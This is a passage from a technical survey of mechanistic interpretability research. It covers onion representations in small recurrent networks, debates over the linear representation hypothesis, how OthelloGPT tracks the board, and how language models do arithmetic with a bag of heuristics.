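A linear probe can read the first token of an onion because that token dominates the state, but the second is harder to read. With the same three tokens and sequences of length two, four of the possible states lie on a horizontal line: b, b at 1.1; b, a at 0.9; a, b at −0.9; and a, a at −1.1. The second token alternates between b and a along this line. A linear probe chooses between b and a by comparing two weighted sums, and the difference between them rises or falls steadily along the line. The probe's choice can therefore change only once, but it would need to change three times to read the second token correctly.

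A nonlinear probe can change its prediction more often than a linear one, but each extra position multiplies the number of changes it needs. To read the ninth token directly, it would have to account for 30⁸ combinations of earlier tokens, or about 656 billion. Subtracting the earlier tokens one at a time reaches the same token in eight steps.

The results for networks of size 64 fit this explanation. The linear probe recovered 1% of sequences, and an ordinary nonlinear probe, which also predicted all the tokens at once, recovered 4%. A new GRU trained to decode the state one token at a time recovered 25% without feedback and 98% with it. The team designed an onion probe, which recovered 97%. It uses a small nonlinear classifier to identify the dominant token, subtracts that token's learned vector at a learned scale, and repeats the process on what is left.

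The format caused the problem, not the size of the state. In networks of the same size trained without feedback, the linear probe recovered 89% of sequences and the ordinary nonlinear probe recovered 95%.

The decoders without feedback that Csordás and colleagues trained could not read an onion, but their conclusion that no such decoder can is too strong. Unrolling the nine rounds of the onion probe would produce a deep feed-forward network that gives the same answers, but an ordinary probe of modest size is very unlikely to learn this computation from examples. When a nonlinear probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that takes more steps to extract.

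### What the successful edit establishes

The magnitude edit also works on large networks. At size 1,024 it succeeds 94% of the time, even though these networks keep each position in its own subspace. So a successful edit doesn't show that a network uses the onion format.

The edit can imitate the other format because its scale can differ between channels. If the scale for position 3 is large in some channels and nearly zero in the rest, the edit changes only those channels, as a subspace edit would. Csordás and colleagues similarly explain that the gates in all the networks start open and then close in order, and that a mixture of channels with different decay rates can approximate even abrupt closing. The onion probe is just as unselective, recovering 96% of sequences from the size-64 networks trained without feedback.

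Several results together therefore support onions in the smallest networks. Both subspace swaps fail, as do probes that read all the positions at once, although these methods mostly work on networks of the same size without feedback. The gates close gradually and in step. At size 64, the magnitude edit reaches 87% with feedback but 41% without it, so it can't reproduce every format.

The same flexibility may make the trained networks less tidy than the two-dimensional example. In a pure onion, a token's vector points in the same direction at every position. If some channels fade faster than others, the direction changes slightly between positions. The paper doesn't report how much the learned scales vary between channels, so it is unclear how close the trained networks come to a pure onion.

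The researchers also supply the edit with the token currently at the position, so the edit doesn't have to decode it from the hidden state. The edit's success shows that certain vectors reliably change the output. The onion probe adds the decoding step by reading the tokens from the state, and together the two methods give a nearly complete translation between hidden states and sequences.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks use onions to save space. Giving each of 30 tokens a separate direction at each of nine positions would take 270 directions (the paper says 300), while an onion needs only 30. A network of size 64 has only 64 dimensions. But lack of space can't be the whole reason, because networks of the same size without feedback use linear subspaces and make no mistakes. Onions seem to require both a small state and feedback. Networks of size 128 are in between, with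 partial success for the pair swap (54%) and the linear probe (31%).

A network can read an onion only in order or in reverse order, so onions would be a poor way to store facts that it might need at any time. They also depend on numerical precision. In the toy model, the ninth token's scale is about 1,500 times smaller than the first's. The trained networks nevertheless worked with a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, possibly because many channels hold redundant copies.

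### The linear representation hypothesis

Csordás and colleagues presented onions as a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. A 2022 Anthropic paper on toy models popularised the phrase. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that had used it by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis without testing it, to justify linear tools such as probes and steering vectors, which researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour.

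Smith (2024), in *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, separated two versions:

- The weak version is that networks represent some features as linear directions.
- The strong version is that networks represent all the features they use as linear directions.

Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong version speculative, and points out that finding many linear features does little to confirm that all features are linear. One clear exception is enough to refute the strong version as a claim about all neural networks. Onions are a good candidate, though they don't refute the weak version. Lee and colleagues complain that almost nothing could refute the weak version, because a nonlinear feature in one network is compatible with linear features elsewhere. They recommend that researchers specify the model, layer, feature and dataset in every such claim. The onion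 result meets that standard, but it is narrow, covering only the token at each position of random sequences in the final hidden state of small GRUs.

Whether an onion is nonlinear depends on the definition. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes the hypothesis as the claim that a layer represents features as a weighted sum of their vectors. An onion fits this definition because it is a weighted sum of token vectors. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah gives a stricter definition, which requires that combining features correspond to adding their vectors and that lengthening a vector correspond to a more intense version of the same feature. Onions meet the first requirement but not the second, because lengthening d's vector moves d towards an earlier position in the sequence instead of making it more d-like.

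Adding a vector works very well for changing the token at a given position of an onion. Replacing d with a at position 2, for example, takes the same vector whatever the other tokens are. But except at the first position, a linear probe can't reliably tell which token is there. Researchers often expect linear probes and added vectors to work on the same concepts, and Lee and colleagues describe a definition by Park and colleagues that requires both, among other things. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

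Another reply is to choose a different feature. In online comments on the essay, Smith notes that a vaguer definition of "feature" could rescue the hypothesis, and that this is a common move. The next token to output, for example, is a linear feature by construction, because a GRU's logits are a linear readout of its hidden state. Changing the feature can be legitimate, and it produced a simpler account of the Othello board. But in the repeat task, we wanted to explain how the network holds the other eight tokens in the meantime, and this feature doesn't explain that.

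Olah's definition also separates onions from a more common kind of exception. Lee and colleagues list circular representations of weekdays and months in language models as counterexamples to the strong version. But a circle lies in a flat plane, and Olah argues that most interpretability methods could adapt to features with several dimensions. If features stopped behaving linearly under addition and scaling, though, he says researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board". Csordás and colleagues quote this remark to explain why their result matters.

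### Beyond small recurrent networks

Csordás and colleagues thought that onion representations might also appear in transformers and in state-space models, a newer family of recurrent designs, but didn't test either. They argue that large language models may also need to save space, because they fit an enormous number of features into a fairly small residual stream. Nobody appears to have found an onion representation in either kind of model yet.

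*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) contains the closest test in a transformer. It examined whether five attention heads that write information about position into the residual stream encode position in the size of the vectors they write. The correlation between size and position was never stronger than 0.31, and position instead traced a smooth curve along two fixed axes. A code based on magnitude is therefore unlikely for those heads. The study didn't look for an onion, which would store the tokens themselves at different magnitudes.

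*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) compared Mamba, a state-space model, with the transformer Pythia and found matching features for 99.98% of their mid-layer representations. The study used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned directions. This method would probably miss the layers of an onion representation, which differ in magnitude, so the match is weak evidence that recurrence makes little difference to how models store sequences.

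Work on other recurrent networks suggests that memory formats vary a great deal:

- *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) analysed more than 35,000 networks and found two different ways of holding a memory. The choice between them depended on the learning rate, the length of the delay and small changes to the task, much as the format in the repeat task depends on feedback.
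- *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) found memories stored on a curved torus that changes shape when the network recalls them.
- *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews experiments by Sharma and colleagues in which very small recurrent networks have to reproduce an input after a delay, which means keeping track of both its value and its age. The review notes that nobody yet knows how common the resulting patterns are in wider networks.

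Storing a sequence as a fading sum is an older idea. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) calculated how accurately one can retrieve items from such sums in networks with random weights. Those networks remember the most recent items best. A GRU that has to repeat a sequence from the beginning instead stores the oldest token most strongly.

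The best evidence for onion representations therefore still comes from the smallest GRUs. Later papers sometimes overstate the finding's scope. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as coming from recurrent networks and small language models, but Csordás and colleagues didn't study any language models. The same paper calls the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformers, mainly for reasons other than the onion finding, and still recommends linear methods as useful approximations.

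### When a map can match anything

Csordás and colleagues hoped their counterexample would encourage researchers to look for nonlinear representations. However, with a sufficiently flexible nonlinear method, researchers will find whatever they look for. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it, if they may translate hidden states with any reversible map.

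The proof relies on a few conditions that often hold approximately. The most important are that different inputs produce different hidden states and that every possible output has a hidden state that produces it. A nonlinear map can then act as a lookup table with an entry for every input. It uses the hidden state to identify the input and look up the value that the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, it converts the result into a hidden state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The interchange test therefore succeeds every time, even though the algorithm is in the map rather than the network.

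The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. In one experiment, a language model reads a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, Sutter, Minder and colleagues matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random, untrained weights.

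Linear maps were more informative. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, their success rose during training roughly in line with the model's own accuracy. The nonlinear maps also did badly on test sentences with names that weren't in their training data, which suggests they had partly memorised the names. The team has no general rule for how complex a map should be. They suggest deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is good reason to expect linear features.

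The onion edit is far more restricted than these maps. For a network of size 64, it has 1,920 numbers for the token vectors and 256 for the scales. There are about 20 trillion sequences of nine tokens, so the edit can't contain an entry for each one. It has to treat every sequence as a combination of the same 30 vectors. The edit usually works, which is good evidence that the network's states have this structure, at least approximately.

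Restricting the map doesn't fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can pass the interchange test with a feature the network doesn't use. A map can link one direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output, so that swapping values along the first moves the hidden state along the second. The team tested this with a rule that no competent language model should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman next to the counter are"). They found a linear map that made a Pythia model appear to follow it.

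Sutter, Yao and colleagues' other example is a feature that researchers had seriously proposed, a variable that Llama 3.1 8B might keep for whether to carry a one. If the model uses this variable to add 27 and 64, copying in its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. A rotation alone couldn't find such a variable, but a rotation followed by a small linear map in two dimensions could. When they removed those two dimensions from the model, its accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model might have compensated for the loss, but the interchange test alone would have suggested that the model depends on this variable.

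A false link of this kind is less likely in the repeat task. The hidden state must contain the token at each position, because the network has no other way to output it, so researchers aren't inventing a variable the network could do without. A learned edit could still change the output by a route the network doesn't normally use.

Philosophers faced a similar problem long before neural networks became common. If any mapping between physical and computational states counts, saying that a system carries out a computation becomes almost trivial. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss which mappings to allow and argue that generalisation and prediction are the best guides. The onion account would be easy to test this way. A formula for the scales fitted to the first eight positions should predict the scale of the ninth. Csordás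 and colleagues don't report trying this.

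## Probes and neuron tests: how a network trained on Othello tracks the board

OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on the board game Othello, also seemed at first to store information in a nonlinear format. In this case, choosing different labels revealed that the format was linear. Researchers can now read the whole board from the network's activations and change its moves by editing those activations. They know much less about how the network works out the board from the moves. The evidence so far suggests that it uses many local rules, some of them only roughly right.

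### A board that nobody described to the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must go on an empty square and trap at least one unbroken line of opposing discs between itself and another of the player's own discs, along a row, column or diagonal. All the trapped discs change colour. For example, with letters for rows and numbers for columns, if Black plays A4 when B4 and C4 are white and D4 is black, B4 and C4 turn black. A game lasts at most 60 moves, and a disc can change colour many times.

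In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network trained only on lists of Othello moves would form an internal model of the board. They trained OthelloGPT, which has eight layers and 25 million parameters, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Because the moves were random, the best possible prediction gives every legal next move the same probability.

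Linear probes correctly classified a square as black, white or empty only about 75% of the time, while small nonlinear probes reached almost 99%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the discs as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) and "yours". With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6%.

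The first linear probes probably failed because they were trained to predict each disc's colour. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. This is an XOR of ownership and turn, which no weighted sum of the two can compute. The original result was correct about colour, but ownership would have been a better feature to probe for.

To test whether the network uses this information, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" in the network's representation of the board by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's top N predictions. The network averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it, counting both missing and illegal moves. Li and colleagues had achieved similar results with a more complicated nonlinear edit,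 even on boards that no legal game could reach.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested whether the network kept a second copy of the board. When they removed the probes' directions at the end of layer 5 (counting from 0) and trained new linear probes, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, about what guessing among three options would give. The test could have missed a nonlinear copy.

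The finding holds for other networks too. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and report that all seven learned the layout of the board. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on two games at once, such as standard Othello and a version that flips only the outermost two captured discs. They could use probes trained on one game to edit the network's representation of the board in the other, almost as well as with probes trained on that other game. So a network can represent the board in the same format under different capture rules.

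The format may also have a shorter description. A set of linear probes has 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) replaced them with one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state:

score of state c on square s = r(s)ᵀ B f(c)

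The probe computes the matrix B from the network's activations. This version reached 99% accuracy with 58% as many parameters. Compressing the 192 directions to the same size without this structure gave only 85% accuracy. The vectors for neighbouring squares also tended to be similar, although the probe was not given information about which squares were neighbours. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg don't claim that the network itself uses separate vectors for squares and states, and they leave the study of its mechanisms to future work.

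### What the edits leave open

Because probes don't show which information a network relies on, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained networks further on small datasets whose labels depended only on the board. A network that uses the board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same position. The Othello networks instead tended to generalise according to which next moves were legal, which is less information than the full board.

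This result is compatible with the successful edits. The network may represent the board in its middle layers and the legal moves in its last layers, and further training might build mostly on the last layers. But finding an accurate board inside a network doesn't guarantee that the network will use it for a new task.

OthelloGPT's behavior also depends on its training games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes an earlier finding by Vafa and others that a version trained on championship games can predict a move after one opening and reject it after another, even though both openings lead to the same board. The version trained on random games doesn't have this problem.

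Even for that version, the edits don't show how the network computes the board from the moves, or the legal moves from the board. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda (2023) expected a modular design, in which many early circuits together compute a single representation of the board that many later circuits use.

The network doesn't always work out the board before the moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg compared the first layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer at which the network's predicted moves were correct. From about move 30 onwards, the correct moves sometimes appeared before the correct board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in the game, most of the board is full and an empty square is more likely to be legal, so a shortcut based on which squares are empty may be enough. Editing the network's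 internal board still changed its predicted moves at this stage, which suggests that it uses both the board and the shortcut.

A person would do the first step, from moves to board, by updating the board after each move. The network can't do this, because it can take 60 updates in a row and the network has only eight layers. It also can't reuse the board it worked out for the previous move. Each layer can read only what earlier layers computed at previous moves, so the finished board after move 20 isn't available to the layers that work out the board after move 21.

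Empty squares are easy to track, because a square outside the centre is empty until it appears in the list of moves. The first attention layer passes on information about which squares have been played, which raises a probe's accuracy on empty and occupied squares from 76.8% to 98.9%. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* gives a similar account. Ownership is harder to track, because it depends on every capture since a disc was placed.

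### One rule in full

Lin and colleagues published an interim study of both steps in 2024. Their best guess was that the network uses a bag of heuristics, but they could not rule out that it also runs a more compact algorithm. Researchers have since proposed that language models also use a bag of heuristics to do arithmetic.

A case study that accompanied their work, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, follows one of these heuristics through the first two layers. It involves neuron 421 in layer 1:

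If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

"Theirs" means the same as "yours" above. Once a player has moved at A4, it is the other player's turn, so any discs just captured count as "theirs". The rule needs no check that D4 is occupied, because D4 is one of the four central squares, which are never empty.

In layer 0, one neuron detects that A4 was just played and helps activate neuron 421. Another fires and suppresses neuron 421 if B4 has not been played yet. Three attention heads switch off this second neuron when B4 appears earlier in the game. A similar check presumably exists for C4, but the case study doesn't trace it.

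The rule checks that B4 and C4 are occupied but not who owns them, so it is wrong when A4 captures along its row or a diagonal and leaves the column unchanged. In 13 of the 50 games in the case study, B4 or C4 did not end up as "theirs" after A4. In six of these, one of the two squares was empty, and the neuron correctly did not fire. In the other seven, both were occupied but at least one belonged to the player about to move, and the neuron fired anyway. The probes took more layers to reach the right answer in these seven games, getting there by layer 3 or 4 in six of them and by layer 1 in the other. Later parts of the network must therefore correct the mistake.

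Even where the rule is right, it explains only part of how the network updates a square. In the game that led to the rule's discovery, C4 went from undecided to "theirs" between layers 0 and 1, and the rule accounted for 20–25% of the change. Two other neurons that also push squares in that column towards "theirs" contributed more.

Lin and colleagues saw signs of the same process in squares across the board. The probes' readings for individual squares often swung back and forth between layers 0 and 4, as they would if the network were adding up many fallible rules. However, the team had trained those probes on layer 6, so some of the swings may come from using them on earlier layers. One traced rule and these unstable readings make a bag of heuristics plausible, but they don't show that the network computes most of the board with such rules.

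### Neurons that detect legal moves

The second step is to find the legal moves. A square is legal if it is empty and, in at least one direction, is followed by one or more opposing discs and then one of the player's own. Lin and colleagues call each such arrangement a board pattern, and there are 1,036 of them.

They treated each neuron as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds a threshold, and scored it using F1. This combines precision, the share of the neuron's "on" positions that contain one of its patterns, with recall, the share of positions containing those patterns in which the neuron is on:

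F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A neuron that never fires wrongly but misses a fifth of the cases where it should fire has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. Across 60,000 positions, Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons with an F1 above 0.99, each for a group of patterns that make the same move legal. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of all patterns. Lowering the F1 threshold to 0.9 raised the coverage to 90.6%.

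The true coverage may be higher. The board has 1,036 possible lines only if the four central squares are counted as targets. Those squares are never empty, so only 960 of the patterns can occur in a game. If the percentages refer to all 1,036, the neurons cover about 81% of the possible patterns at the strict threshold and 98% at the looser one.

A high F1, like a successful probe, doesn't show what the network does with the information. When Lin and colleagues ablated pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the move each neuron detects fell by 1.5 percentage points on average. This is a modest effect, since each move should have a probability of about 10% when ten are legal. Other neurons detecting the same move may make up for the loss.

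In layer 7, the last layer, ablation had the opposite effect and raised the move's probability by 15 points. These neurons detect legal moves just as reliably, but they suppress those moves, which F1 scores alone don't show. Lin and colleagues suggest that the neurons even out the probabilities, since the network's training rewards it for treating all legal moves alike.

### Stricter tests of the neurons

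Singh and colleagues extended this work with decision trees, which predict a neuron's activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When the team replaced neurons that passed this cut-off with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons or fixing them at their average activations made its predictions much worse. The replacement test is better evidence than an F1 score because it checks whether the description can replace the neuron.

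They also tested whether neurons are as specific as their trees imply. For each square, they chose two patterns that make it legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They ablated all the neurons that the trees linked to the first pattern and used positions with only the second as a control. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 block:

| | First pattern present | Only second pattern present |
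|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Cases where it fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The neurons matter more for the patterns that their trees describe. But in more than 90% of cases, the move kept at least 1% of its original probability after the network lost every neuron linked to the pattern. Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of predicting legal moves that they haven't found. The trees also fail to describe more than half of layer 5, which may involve longer rules or computations spread over many neurons.

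In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) studied the first step and proposed a smaller role for the neurons. In this account, attention copies each disc's owner from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to those that flipped the disc. The neurons would then only need to add the latest move and its captures. A simplified version of this copying agreed with the attention layers' output on 81.8% of occupied squares, whereas random guesses between the two possible owners would agree on about half. Maar considers the account a rough approximation.

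For the captures, Maar defined exact rules, each specifying a disc at the end of a line, a direction and the number of discs to flip. Many of these rules had matching neurons. Maar then took individual moves, worked out which rules applied, and set every neuron in a layer to its average value except those matching the rules. If the matching neurons implemented the rules, the layer should still have marked the right discs as flipped. The layer did no better than when Maar set all its neurons to their averages, except in later layers, where many neurons matched a rule and so kept their original values.

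Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons follow interpretable rules. Maar also warns that the experiment covered only one kind of rule and, with only one example thoroughly checked, may contain a bug.

The result counts more against exact rules than against a bag of heuristics. Neuron 421 would not fit Maar's format, because it ignores who owns B4 and C4. If the network relies on rough rules that correct one another, keeping a few neurons and averaging out the rest would remove the corrections. Singh and colleagues had more success partly because they asked an easier question. Detecting a legal move requires only the current board, which the network has already computed by layer 5.

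### When many rules are one algorithm

Readers of the 2024 study made the more basic objection that a crisp algorithm might look exactly like this inside a transformer. An ordinary program for finding legal moves uses a few nested loops over squares, directions and distances, which the processor runs as a long series of small local checks. If the checks all happened at once, the loops would disappear, and an observer would see only a mass of apparently unrelated tests.

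Computer scientists face the same problem with Boolean circuits. A circuit takes inputs of one fixed length, so each length needs its own circuit, and the circuits for different lengths could have nothing in common. Theorists call a family of circuits uniform if a single program can generate all of them. By analogy, the network's rules amount to one algorithm if a short description generates the whole list.

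The board patterns pass this test easily. The definition of a legal move generates all 1,036 of them, with 336 along rows, 336 along columns and 364 along diagonals. A network with one perfect detector for each pattern would be running the textbook algorithm in parallel, so calling it a bag of heuristics would be misleading. OthelloGPT's pattern neurons come fairly close to this, although they group the patterns unevenly and other mechanisms do some of the computation.

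The capture rule would not generate the board-tracking rule of neuron 421, which fires on some boards where the column hasn't changed. Lin and colleagues also report that the neuron's rule doesn't carry over to equivalent squares elsewhere on the board. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule leaves out a check on D4 that it would need in most other columns. Mirror images would be a fairer comparison. Reflecting the board across a diagonal leaves the starting position unchanged, so each rule about a column has an equally valid counterpart about a row. If a short description generates the network's rules, it should produce these pairs. Nobody appears to have checked whether the network has them.

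Maar's account of attention is more promising as a compact description because it applies the same copying process to every square, but it is only partly accurate. A short description could generate rough rules as well as exact ones, for example by specifying how to copy old owners, guess the latest captures and correct the guesses over several layers. This may be close to the best method available to the network, since it can't build on its own finished board. To count as the network's algorithm, such an account would have to predict which rough rules the network has and where they fail.

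The network's mistakes don't settle whether it uses a bag of heuristics. Its top choice is illegal only about 0.007% of the time in Maar's tests, but Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. Linear probes could distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, failing to capture, and making a move legal only for the opponent. A bag of heuristics might well fail more often late in the game, when there are more captures to track, but so might any method that has to compress up to 60 updates into eight layers. Cao and colleagues did not test whether editing the activations can cause each kind of mistake, and left that to future work.

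## Removing neurons: arithmetic in language models as a bag of heuristics

Many language models can complete "226 − 68 =" without writing down any working. Schoolchildren learn a short procedure that works for every pair of numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that the models they tested use a bag of heuristics instead. Lin and colleagues suggested much the same about OthelloGPT that year. The main evidence for arithmetic came from removing neurons and checking which answers the models then got wrong.

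### Where models do arithmetic

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used activation patching, one layer and one token at a time, to trace how a model gets from the operands (the numbers in the question) to the answer. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the largest effects came from the first layer's neurons at the operands, attention in the middle layers at the last token, and neurons a few layers later at the same token.

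To find which layers carry the operands and which carry only the answer, the researchers also swapped activations between questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. These swaps should still have an effect in layers that carry the operands, but not in layers that carry only the answer. The late neurons' share of the total effect across neuron layers fell from 40.2% to 4.4%, while the pattern for attention hardly changed. Attention therefore apparently brings the operands to the last token, where neurons turn them into an answer.

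*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) reports an abrupt handover of this kind in Llama 3 8B. Replacing the last token's activations with those from another three-digit addition had no effect up to layer 16, but from layer 17 it changed the answer every time. With attention removed from the last 15 of its 32 layers, the model still correctly answered at least 99.9% of the sums it had previously got right.

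Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260 with 99.7% accuracy. They then measured how each layer changed the logits of the candidate answers. For 15 + 93, some layers raised the logits of all the numbers near 108, while others raised those of all the numbers that share a remainder with 108, such as every even number. A Fourier transform of these changes showed strong short waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, along with much longer ones. The long waves give the answer's rough size, and the short ones identify the exact number.

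Removing the long waves from the neuron layers cut accuracy to 35.9% and produced errors of 10, 50 or 100. Removing the short waves from attention cut accuracy to 78.4%, with errors smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues concluded that neurons mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly works out remainders. This division may not hold in other models, since Llama 3 8B does not need its late attention layers.

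The waves seem to be more general. GPT-J and Phi-2 had similar ones without any extra training. The waves also help a model learn to add. A small GPT-2 trained only on addition reached 54% accuracy, but 100% when it started with number embeddings from a model trained on ordinary text.

### Narrowing the circuit to 200 neurons per layer

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without training them further. Each prompt had four tokens: two numbers up to 300 with one of the four basic operators between them, followed by an equals sign. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly with a single token.

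The route in Llama 3 8B was the same as before. One attention head copies the first operand to the last token, another copies the second operand, and a third copies the operator. The whole circuit consists of six such heads for most operators, or 20 for multiplication, and all the layers of neurons. When everything outside the circuit was set to its average, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.96.

The circuit's 96% score is based on the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit, rescaled so that the full model scores 1 and a model with every part averaged scores 0. It isn't the share of answers the circuit gets right. If the correct answer had a logit of 19 and a wrong one had 20, the ratio would be 0.95 even though the answer was wrong.

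Linear probes could read the answer at the last token from layer 16 onwards, so the team patched the neurons there one at a time and found that very few had much effect. Keeping the 200 most important neurons in each of these layers, about 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness. About 45% of the important neurons for each operator were unique to that operator.

### Matching neurons to rules

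For each important neuron, the team plotted its activation for every pair of operands. They also examined the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, to see which numbers it promotes. Neuron 12439 in layer 24, for example, is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. From plots like these they drew up a list of rule types:

- **Ranges.** An operand or the answer lies in a certain interval.
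- **Remainders.** An operand or the answer leaves a certain remainder. One multiplication neuron responds to multiples of 13, and the ten numbers it promotes most, including 364, 585 and 936, are all multiples of 13.
- **Digit patterns.** One addition neuron responds to answers with 6 as their tens digit and promotes numbers such as 164, 363 and 464.
- **Equal operands.** A subtraction neuron detects that the two numbers are the same and promotes 0.
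- **Small sets of answers.** These occur only in division. One neuron promotes 1, 2, 7 and 8.

Neurons that respond to both operands tend to promote possible answers directly, while those that respond to only one often supply information to later layers.

A program then matched neurons to rules. One rule was that the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. With operands from 0 to 300, 4,216 subtractions satisfy it. To test a neuron against it, the program found the 4,216 subtractions for which the neuron most raised the correct answer's logit. If at least 60% of them satisfied the rule, the program labeled the neuron with it. For rules about a single operand, the program used the neuron's activation alone. A neuron could have several labels, and 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operator received at least one.

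### From 226 − 68 to 158

Each matching rule raises the logits of many numbers, and the correct answer wins because more of the rules favour it. In this simplified version of the team's running example, the range rule belongs to neuron 12439, and the other three are illustrations of types that the team found:

| Rule | 158 | 156 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | yes | yes | yes | no |
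| Even | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Remainder of 3 when divided by 5 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Tens digit is 5 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Rules satisfied | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No other number up to 1,000 satisfies all four. Rules about single operands can contribute earlier. For example, 226 and 68 are both even, so their difference is also even.

In the real model, many more neurons contribute, by different amounts, and some don't respond to prompts that fit their rule. The account doesn't require the neurons to act in any particular order, so the team calls it a bag.

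### What removal did

Nikankin and colleagues tested the account by removing neurons in two ways. First, they set all the neurons labeled with a given rule to zero, one rule at a time. For most rules, accuracy fell more on prompts that fit the rule than on prompts that didn't. The average fall was 29 points, from 95%. The team says accuracy didn't fall further because each prompt also fits other rules and some neurons respond to only part of what their rule covers.

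In the second experiment, the researchers listed the rules that fitted each prompt's operands and correct answer, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules for that prompt. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated labels. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

The labels therefore predict which neurons matter for which prompts, a much stronger result than showing that the neurons matter for arithmetic in general.

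The team also compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons, not fewer as the team had suspected, but those neurons raised the correct answer's logit slightly less in total. This suggests that errors come from weak support for the right answer rather than missing rules, although the gap was small.

Nikankin and colleagues contrast these errors with the reliability of a true algorithm, but the errors depend partly on the prompt, which weakens the contrast. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 97% of their additions and about 99% of Yan's, even though Yan's used larger numbers. Yan's prompts began with the word "Calculate".

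To see how the rules develop, the team examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. The final set of neurons appeared gradually. At each stage, neurons that kept their label to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the labelled neurons' total contribution. Removing matching neurons also severely damaged the model's arithmetic at every stage, so the team found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

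However, Pythia-6.9B is a poor model for studying arithmetic. Even after training, it gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. It gets 75% of divisions right, but half of the division problems have the answer 0. Because the team tested only prompts the model got right, its training history reveals little about how a model becomes good at arithmetic. The history also starts at the first saved copy that performed reasonably well, and the model could have used a different method before then.

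### How much the rules explain

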